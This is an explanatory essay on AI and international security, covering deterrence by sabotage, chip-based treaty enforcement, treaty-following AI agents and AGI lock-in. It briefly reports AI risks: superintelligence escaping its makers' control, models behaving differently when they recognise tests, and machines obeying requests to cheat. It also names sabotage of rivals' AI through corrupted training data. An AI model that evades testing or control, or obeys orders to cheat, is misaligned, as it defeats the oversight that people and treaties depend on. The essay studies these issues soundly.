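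The objection Buterin takes most seriously is that if superintelligence is only a few years away, there may be no time to refit the world's buildings and rewrite its software. He first proposes legal liability for the people who use, offer and develop AI. He would also consider making the owners of equipment liable if an AI hijacks it to cause a catastrophe, which would give them a reason to secure it. If that proved too weak, he would want governments to be able to cut the world's computing power by 90 to 99 percent for one or two years at a critical moment. If a defensive balance needs such a pause to get started, it depends, at least at first, on the pause holding.

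### What attackers achieved with the PHP flaws

In October 2026, attackers and defenders raced over software that much of the internet depends on. Security researchers auditing PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70 percent of websites, found two critical flaws with help from OpenAI and Google models. PHP's developers released emergency fixes on 21 October, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026).

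Word of the flaws leaked early, and many people feared that attackers with AI would exploit them before the fixes were in place. The BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites, according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026). By 26 October attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had left vulnerable on purpose, but nobody had reported mass attacks, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026).

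This is mildly encouraging for the defensive case. Defenders reached the flaws early enough to fix them, and the attackers' known successes over the next five days were all against decoys. But five days is short, and a careful intruder would try to stay out of such reports. The defence also worked partly because some organisations restricted their own services, which they could not do every week.

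PHP was also a favourable case, because its developers could send one fix to everyone. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, point out that power grids and water systems can go years or decades without updates. Their operators often cannot shut down the machines to update them, and some of the companies that wrote the software no longer exist. Better discovery of vulnerabilities can leave these operators worse off, because a published fix also shows attackers where to look. AI could therefore give well-run websites the advantage over attackers while leaving water plants more exposed.

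### Why biology is harder to defend

Hendrycks (an AI safety researcher), Schmidt (a former head of Google) and Wang (founder of the data company Scale AI) think attackers have a strong advantage in biology. Developing a cure for an engineered disease takes far longer than the disease takes to spread, and many known viruses still have no cure. A pathogen also copies itself, so a small release can become a worldwide disaster.

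In the software model, the defender wins by finding every flaw, but nobody can list every possible pathogen in advance, and even a perfect vaccine has to reach billions of people one at a time. Buterin therefore relies heavily on clean air and masks, which work against many airborne diseases at once, including ones that nobody has identified. They would not stop a disease that spreads through food or insects, and an outbreak could easily come before the filters are installed.

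Defences against disease have the advantage of alarming nobody. In Jervis's table, they belong in the box where aggression can benefit the attacker but peaceful states can protect themselves without threatening others. Two AI rivals could cooperate on them even if they distrusted each other about everything else.

### Safety through retaliation

Jervis explains that there is no real defence against a large nuclear attack, and that countries are safe because they could destroy an attacker in return. A country that could shield its cities from retaliation could attack without fear, so a shield looks like preparation for war. The United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defences in 1972 partly for this reason. Missiles hidden in submarines looked peaceful by comparison in 1978, when they were too inaccurate to destroy most military targets. A programme of defensive technology can therefore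 weaken deterrence if it includes an AI-designed missile shield, but clean air has no such effect.

Hendrycks and colleagues apply the logic of mutual vulnerability to AI in Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Any state that makes an aggressive bid for dominance through AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the project, because a superintelligence would threaten them as much if it escaped its makers' control as if it obeyed. MAIM needs no deal, unlike the AI Futures Project's mutually assured compute destruction, which punishes violations of one. Hendrycks and colleagues think MAIM already describes relations between the AI superpowers.

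The sabotage could escalate from spying to hidden interference, such as corrupting training data or making chips fail more often. Open cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling or power supply would follow, then missile strikes, and finally wider hostilities, including threats against targets unrelated to AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues write that the MAIM standoff "is not meant to persist for decades". They expect it to push states that want better AI towards openness and inspection, which would reduce their risk of sabotage. MAIM is therefore closer to a pause with unusually violent enforcement than to an end state.

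### What the threat of sabotage needs

MAIM can keep the peace only if rivals can see dangerous projects, reach them, agree on what counts as dangerous, and keep any retaliation limited. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr of RAND doubts that most of these conditions would be met.

An AI project is easiest to detect when it needs an enormous data centre. Hendrycks and colleagues add that a single unknown flaw in iPhones or in the messaging program Slack would be enough to spy on most AI companies. Mazarr replies that intelligence about a rival's progress is unlikely to be good enough to justify starting a war. Detection becomes harder as progress depends more on algorithms. In *AI and International Security* (2026), written at OpenAI, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues warn that an advance inside a small data centre may be essentially invisible from outside.

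Whether rivals could reach their targets depends on what they have to destroy. Nobody can currently defend an above-ground data centre from hypersonic missiles, according to Hendrycks and colleagues, and building one deep underground would take three to five times as long and push the total cost into the hundreds of billions of dollars. Mazarr counters that hundreds of sites matter to a country's AI, and that neither the United States nor China could hit them all in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and colleagues expect cyberattacks to make missile strikes unnecessary. A cyberattack could ruin one training run, but the victim would keep its chips and researchers and be more careful next time, so sabotage on that scale would delay it by months.

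Red lines are the weakest part of a balance of mutual threats. Hendrycks and colleagues fear an intelligence explosion, so the natural place to draw a line is the point at which AI research becomes fully automated. But AI already does a large part of this work, and its share grows gradually, so there may be no particular day on which a company crosses that line. Mazarr sees no obvious threshold at which to attack.

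To limit retaliation, Hendrycks and colleagues propose building data centres far from cities and using inspections to separate dangerous projects from ordinary services. They also want rivals to discuss the steps of escalation in advance, so that neither mistakes a cyberattack for the start of a war. Limiting retaliation becomes harder as economies depend more on AI. In ten years, the kind of strike that would damage a research project today could shut down hospitals and banks, and a government would probably respond as it would to any attack on its population.

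### Is a data centre more like a city or a submarine?

Mazarr argues that MAIM reverses the logic of the Cold War because each side threatens to strike first. Nuclear peace held because each side could absorb an attack and still retaliate, so neither gained by striking first. He fears a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror" in which both governments scrutinise every sign of progress with near paranoia.

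His alternative, which he calls Resilient Equilibrium, begins with a formal promise by the United States and China not to attack each other's AI programmes. Each country would watch the other closely and avoid falling far behind. They would also make their societies harder to hurt and protect their AI infrastructure by hiding, spreading out and hardening it.

Hendrycks and colleagues propose almost the opposite. They want rivals to agree not to fortify their data centres, much as the 1972 treaty limited missile defences, because even a rumour of fortification could suggest that a country was preparing a bid for dominance. Jervis's account of nuclear weapons can support either side. Protecting data centres frees their owner to attack if they are like cities, but lets the owner wait and respond later if they are like submarines. The same data centre could serve either purpose, since it could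 train a superintelligence or help a country catch up with a rival that had one, so no rule about fortification will reassure everybody for long.

Mazarr's plan also has a drawback that he does not discuss. Data centres hidden well enough to survive an attack are also hidden from treaty inspectors, so two countries that followed his advice for ten years would find it much harder to move to verified restraint.

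Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied to critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), defending deterrence as preferable to the alternatives. *Superintelligence Strategy* had already argued that governments will break a voluntary halt because no one can verify it or punish cheating, that a national project to win a monopoly will provoke an attack, and that leaving AI unregulated will arm terrorists. This is a good case against one country seeking dominance, but a weaker one against a verified halt, because the simplest inspections could begin now.

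The two approaches can also be combined. The treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues keeps sabotage and strikes as a last resort, and its cap on training calculations provides the clear red line that MAIM lacks. If inspectors had found a forbidden training run, a government that attacked the data centre would have a much better chance of persuading others that the attack was limited and justified, but it would still have to persuade a nuclear power not to hit back.

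### When power shifts quickly

Pruet and colleagues describe two countries, one of which is permanently behind in AI and must choose between waiting and attacking the leader's programme. If AI improves gradually as resources grow, the follower loses more by attacking than by waiting. If abilities jump and quickly give the leader a decisive advantage, attacking can be the less bad choice. They add that a government which believes it has time to respond is less likely to strike, even if it is wrong.

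Mazarr's confidence rests on his expectation that superintelligence will arrive through many small and uneven steps, with no single moment at which one country could dominate. MAIM is mostly unnecessary if he is right, but if one country could suddenly pull ahead, the threat of sabotage becomes more credible and the follower must decide within weeks, on poor evidence, whether to start a fight. Powell likewise finds that sudden shifts in power cause wars that gradual shifts do not. A balance of sabotage is therefore least stable when a sudden lead is possible, which is the situation its supporters designed it for. A leader that moved fast enough might also become able to block sabotage before it came.

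A balance of defence can also fail quickly if one side's AI improves faster than the other's. The software model assumes that both improve together. Suppose both sides have found all 100 flaws that their models can recognise in a program, leaving an attacker none to use. If one side then builds a model that can recognise another 100 flaws of a kind that older models miss, it can exploit them until its rival catches up. A lead of a few months is therefore enough to make attacks possible again.

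Nuclear retaliation, which stands behind both balances, could erode in the same way. Pruet and colleagues ask what would happen if AI made undersea sensing advance ten times as fast from 2030. By 2040 the field would have made a century's progress at the old pace, before the last of America's twelve planned Columbia-class submarines had made its first patrol. If rivals could find those submarines, the United States could no longer count on them to survive an attack.

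### When there are more than two rivals

Before 1914, Germany could not hold off France and Russia together, so its generals planned to defeat one quickly and then turn on the other. Jervis argues that even a Germany content with its borders would have been pushed towards such a plan. An AI power facing several competitors might likewise feel it had to disable the nearest one early.

When countries deter each other by threatening sabotage, each additional country creates more opportunities for a mistaken attack. If each country had a 2 percent chance per year of wrongly launching an open attack on any given rival's AI programme, the chance of at least one such attack in a year would be about 4 percent with two countries. With five countries, there would be 20 possible attacker-and-victim pairs, and the chance would rise to 33 percent. These figures are invented, and real mistakes would not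 be independent, but the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of countries. A victim with four rivals may also be unable to tell which of them corrupted its training run, and an anonymous saboteur has little reason to fear retaliation.

Threats also do little against terrorists, who may have nothing a government can threaten. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore add a separate programme to keep advanced chips and powerful models away from terrorists. Defence copes better with many attackers, because a filter or a secure program works against the fifth as well as the first. Jervis also observes that alliances of roughly equal states usually form to preserve the existing order, since partners in conquest would quarrel over the gains.

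### When an alarm is false

Suppose that in any year a rival has a 2 percent chance of secretly making a bid for dominance. Intelligence agencies notice 90 percent of real bids, but they also raise a false alarm in 10 percent of ordinary years. Real bids would then produce alarms in 1.8 percent of all years, and false alarms would occur in 9.8 percent, so a government that attacked at every alarm would be wrong about five times out of six.

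It might attack anyway, because attacking on such weak evidence is the better gamble if ignoring a real bid would be more than about six times as bad as an attack and its consequences. Leaders who think that losing the race means losing their country's independence could easily judge ignoring a real bid to be that bad. They could justify covert sabotage even more easily, since its consequences would be smaller.

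Strong defence removes much of the pressure to strike first. A government that expects an attack to fail can respond to an alarm by putting its defences on alert, which does little harm if the alarm is false and does not threaten its neighbours. This is the best reason to build defences even in fields where they will never be complete, because a country does not have to strike first to prevent an attack it can survive.

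Large training runs make false alarms especially likely. Hendrycks and colleagues note that the results of such runs are unpredictable even without bugs, which gives saboteurs good cover. It could also lead a company whose run failed by chance to blame a foreign government. The channel for AI incidents that the United States and China promised in September 2026 would let a government that suspected sabotage ask about it before retaliating.

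## Could machines enforce promises that states cannot?

Outside powers have guaranteed agreements in some civil wars, but none could guarantee a treaty between the United States and China, so some researchers propose building machines to enforce one. The simplest proposal is a chip that blocks forbidden computations, and the most ambitious is an AI that holds governments to a treaty for centuries.

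### Chips that carry out the limits

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes adding a second "guarantee" processor to each AI chip and sealing it in a tamper-resistant enclosure. This processor could certify to a foreign government that a training run had stayed under an agreed limit, without revealing the program. It could also block a run that would exceed the limit. Breaking the seal would wipe the device's secret keys. Such a device would ease the problem Coe and Vaynman describe, that inspections can expose secrets.

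*Part III* of the same series (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) compares two kinds of agreement. Under a verification agreement, the chips only report, and governments respond to cheating by other means, probably by no longer complying themselves. Under a ruleset agreement, the chips block forbidden work, and nobody can change the rules without digital signatures from the other parties.

Their model asks when one of two rival blocs would gain by cheating. Keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each bloc, and winning an AI race is worth *W*. Losing the race and suffering a catastrophe are both worth 0. A race ends in catastrophe with probability *p*. If it does not, the bloc that cheated first wins with probability *q*. Cheating does not pay as long as

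*W* × (1 − *p*) × *q* < 1.

| Value of winning (*W*) | Risk of catastrophe in a race (*p*) | Agreement holds if the cheat's chance of winning (*q*) is below |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 5 percent | 70 percent |
| 1.5 | 10 percent | 74 percent |
| 2 | 10 percent | 56 percent |
| 2 | 33 percent | 75 percent |
| 4 | 10 percent | 28 percent |

Aarne and Petrie favour the second row and think fast detection could keep a cheat's chances of winning below 74 percent. But they say governments that valued territory and resources in proportion to their size would put *W* between 2 and 10. In the last row, no agreement between equals would hold, since the first to cheat should have at least an even chance of winning. As in Gan's model, the result depends mostly on how much leaders want to win.

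The paper also contains a slip that makes agreements look safer than they are when *W* is large. If a race is dangerous enough, cheating is never worthwhile, even for a bloc that is certain to win. Aarne and Petrie say this happens when *p* > 1/*W*, but their own inequality gives *p* > 1 − 1/*W*. When *W* is 4, the correct threshold is 75 percent, not 25 percent.

They acknowledge that treating defeat as equal to catastrophe is another generous assumption. If losing to a human rival were worth 0.3, the 74 percent threshold would fall to 68 percent. The leader in a race might also refuse to sign. With an 80 percent chance of winning and *W* at 1.5, it would gain from an agreement only if the risk of catastrophe exceeded about 17 percent or the other side offered concessions.

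### Why blocking can fail worse than reporting

A ruleset enforced by chips looks stronger than a promise between states because no government can suddenly abandon it. A country with its own chip factories could still leave by making ordinary chips, but that would take time and give its rivals warning.

The danger is a flaw that lets one country unlock its chips while its rivals' chips still obey the rules. Suppose, using invented figures, that a country that cheats has a 55 percent chance of winning under a verification agreement, because the other side can respond at once, and a 90 percent chance after secretly breaking a ruleset. With *W* at 1.5 and *p* at 10 percent, cheating is worth 0.74 under the verification agreement and 1.2 under the ruleset, so the same government would keep the first and break the second. It might even refuse to sign the next software update, and that refusal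 could shut down its rivals' chips. Aarne and Petrie conclude that verification agreements would probably be more stable.

Verification agreements have a different weakness because they leave a large overhang of unrestricted chips. Aarne and Petrie concede that a ruleset would be safer if a few hours of cheating could be decisive, which they considered implausible in 2025. Under Davidson's rule for Plan A, an intelligence explosion in 2040 would take about 14 hours. If compute grew that much, a ruleset could become the safer agreement.

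### Who would build and audit the enforcer?

A government will not trust a device that its rival could have sabotaged. Aarne and Petrie note suspicions that the US National Security Agency secretly weakened two American encryption standards. They suggest rivals could design the device together and justify every choice to each other. Or each bloc could make its own guarantee processor, and the device would lock if the two processors disagreed. They advise against letting one bloc make the only processor in the other's chips, because a hidden flaw could let the maker switch those chips off.

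Inspectors would also have to watch the factories and test finished devices. If they tested one device in every thousand, they would have a 63 percent chance of finding at least one of 1,000 sabotaged devices, but only about a 10 percent chance if 100 were sabotaged. A state would need many sabotaged chips to train a forbidden model but perhaps only one to steal a finished model.

Governments could avoid shared processors if they gave up automatic blocking. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes tapping every cable that leaves a data centre and recording a short mathematical fingerprint of the traffic. An auditor could later demand the original data and check it against the fingerprint in a secure facility. Passive devices that split the light in an optical fibre would copy the signal, so neither side would need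 to trust the other's processor.

### When the rules need changing

Aarne and Petrie suggest that all the major powers sign each update to a ruleset and that each update expire after, say, three months. If nobody signed a new one, the chips would lock. New START's expiry freed both sides from its limits, but an update's expiry would stop everyone's AI.

This lets each signatory coerce the others. If a majority could extend the old rules, two of three signatories could threaten the third. If one signature were enough, a government could publicly accept stricter rules and secretly extend the old ones for its own data centres.

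Requiring unanimity would also let the government least worried about AI set the pace of any tightening. One remedy is for chips to revert, if talks fail, to a permanent set of basic permissions, such as running models already judged safe. Hospitals could then keep using AI during a dispute. Aarne and Petrie think early versions of the technology could not easily support this.

### What exists today

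Intel and AMD already sell chips with secure enclaves, sealed-off areas where a program runs hidden from the computer's owner. The chip signs a report of the software it has loaded, and a remote user can check that report. But *Double Blind Evals* (2026) explains that a flaw in any one of the trusted layers could defeat the protection. Commercial chipmakers also design for weaker attackers than a treaty would face. Scher and Thiergart assume that a state might spend billions of dollars to subvert verification.

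The United States is still debating a much simpler requirement, that exported chips report their location. One method times a chip's reply to a signal. A reply within a hundredth of a second means the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away, because nothing travels faster than light. The Chip Security Act would allow this method, but according to *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), the Commerce Department could choose inspections instead, and these could be announced in advance.

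The industry's trade association calls the bill's tracking requirements "potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, says Nvidia representatives privately told him the company, a member of the association, could meet them (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026).

The more ambitious devices are behind schedule. The *flex HEGs memo* (2024) predicted convincing prototypes by the end of 2025 if researchers pooled their efforts. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (April 2026) still classed the design as needing research.

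| Mechanism | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Secure enclaves that show which software ran | On sale, but not built to withstand a determined state |
| Location checks on exported chips | Nvidia reportedly considers them feasible; a US bill was under negotiation in November |
| Fingerprinting a data centre's traffic | A design; Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to take a small team a few months |
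| Guarantee processors that certify or block training | Needs research |
| Chips that need several governments' approval to start training | Speculative, with no prototype |

### AI agents that refuse to break a treaty

Chip monitoring will miss many violations, because the harm often lies in how people use the results of a computation. *Treaty-Following AI* therefore proposes that governments deploy AI agents that follow orders unless an order would breach a chosen treaty. Before acting, an agent would find the relevant clause, weigh the plausible readings, estimate the risk of a breach and refuse if the risk was too high.

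Without such a rule, AI could make treaties easier to break. An official who orders a secret violation today needs people to carry it out, and some may refuse or tell a journalist. *Treaty-Following AI* cites experiments in which machines obeyed requests to cheat far more often than people did.

AI models are already fairly good at legal argument. In 2025, organisers of an experiment anonymously entered AI-written arguments in the Jessup competition, a leading student contest in international law. The entries earned average to superior scores, though judges found their legal analysis weaker than their organisation. When the law professors Ashley Deeks and Duncan Hollis tested models, they found that the models described the correct method for identifying a rule of customary law but did not follow it. Newer models probably reason better, but a more capable agent could also justify a breach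 more convincingly.

The harder problem is showing a rival that the agents will behave as promised. Models sometimes act differently when they recognise a test, and a government could show inspectors one version and deploy another. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) adds that current training methods sometimes fail to produce the intended behaviour even when the developer is sincere.

### An AI with the power to punish

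The speculative essay *Freeing Thucydides* describes AI systems that control weapons and enforce a settlement between states. The title refers to the Thucydides trap, the danger that a declining power will attack a rising one. Citizens can rely on contracts because the state punishes people who break them. An AI that reliably followed fixed rules might enforce agreements between governments in the same way, and it could examine their secrets without passing them on.

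The proposal requires AIs that can construct a deal and people who trust them. The essay is fairly optimistic about both. Rival AIs could jointly train a successor or inspect each other's weights, and AIs with incompatible goals could agree on a lottery. Leaders who already relied on AI to run their armies might accept its advice that a settlement was better than war. Small agreements could then grow into a permanent one.

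That trust is also a weakness. If the AI advising a leader to sign would later hold the weapons, the leader would need an independent way to check its advice. AIs might also be loyal to the leaders personally, in which case the essay warns that a few rulers could divide the world among themselves.

A deal may also come too late. A reader of the essay objected that, as the stakes rise, governments may find the uncertainty intolerable and fight before they reach one. The essay concedes that one country could gain a decisive advantage before then. Leskelä's *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios* stresses that the ability to make credible commitments changes bargaining at every level. That ability also makes threats more believable, so a government could bind a machine to attack unless its rival gave way.

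### Automatic punishment and false alarms

Davidson doubts that a betrayed government would destroy a cheating state's data centres if it expected to lose its own. An automatic system could remove that doubt, because no leader would have to decide after the betrayal. But nobody could stop the system if the alarm were false.

In September 1983, Soviet warning satellites mistook sunlight on clouds for American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm false, partly because it showed only five missiles, too few for a real first strike. A system built to retaliate by rule might not have allowed for that judgement.

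Even a very accurate system could raise a false alarm if it ran for decades. With a one in 100,000 chance of a false alarm each day, it would have about a 10 percent chance of at least one over thirty years. With a daily chance of one in 10,000, that would rise to 67 percent. Two linked systems could make matters worse if each treated the other's response as a new attack.

Governments could automate only punishments that they can reverse, such as suspending a data centre's licence for a day, and leave decisions about destruction to people. This would make mistakes less harmful, but Davidson's doubt about whether anyone would carry out the severe punishment would apply again. The milder penalty would deter only if it took effect before the cheat gained a decisive lead, so automatic enforcement still needs a long enough response window.

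### Would states agree to be bound?

The major powers have the most to lose from an enforcer they cannot overrule, so they would probably demand a veto over its rules. Aarne and Petrie expect governments to consider their proposal only if they come to believe AI is as dangerous as nuclear weapons. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) cites the cooperation that followed the Cuban Missile Crisis and the attacks of 11 September 2001 as evidence that a severe shock can make even rivals act quickly. But if governments wait for a shock, the devices may not be built in time.

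### Fixed goals for very long periods

Treaties and constitutions change partly because the people behind them die and their successors want something else. In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued that AGI could remove this source of change. MacAskill restates the argument in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), beginning with a single dominant power that wants to preserve a constitution:

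1. Developers train an AGI to understand the constitution and make enforcing it the AGI's goal.
2. The rulers give it enough power to do so, for example by making every military and police machine obey the constitution.
3. They store copies of the AGI in several places, so that no single disaster can destroy it.
4. As the working systems learn and change, the rulers reload the original and use it to check that the others still have the same goals.

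MacAskill compares the fourth step to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to interpret the American constitution. The arrangement also has to survive outsiders, either because no rivals remain or because defence is so strong that none can conquer it.

Rulers could start with a system that secures their power for only ten years, then use that time to secure the next twenty, and then the next forty. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". If the first period carries a 10 percent risk of failure and the risk halves with each new period, the system has about an 81 percent chance of lasting indefinitely. If the risk stays at 10 percent per period, its chance of survival keeps shrinking, but it still has a 35 percent chance of lasting more than 10,000 years. The argument therefore depends on the yearly risk of failure falling.

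The first step is the weakest, because nobody yet knows how to give an AI a complicated goal and prove that the AI has it. The later steps would preserve any mistake made here, since comparing a system with the original shows only that its goals have not changed. The original might also apply the text badly to questions its drafters never imagined, such as whether a digital mind is a citizen.

Holden Karnofsky thinks AI could make this the most important century. In Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century"*, he named lock-in as one of the weakest parts of his case and called his treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy". *AGI and Lock-in* later made the argument in more detail, but it could not supply a working method of alignment.

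MacAskill thinks two countries could use the same steps to enforce a treaty indefinitely. Each would need proof that every military and police AI in the other country was aligned with the treaty, which would take a far better understanding of how AI models work inside. One secret army of machines would be enough to defeat the treaty. He adds that desirable treaties need not last forever. Governments could include an expiry date or an amendment procedure so they could correct mistakes, but the people who controlled the amendments could also use them to undo the promise.
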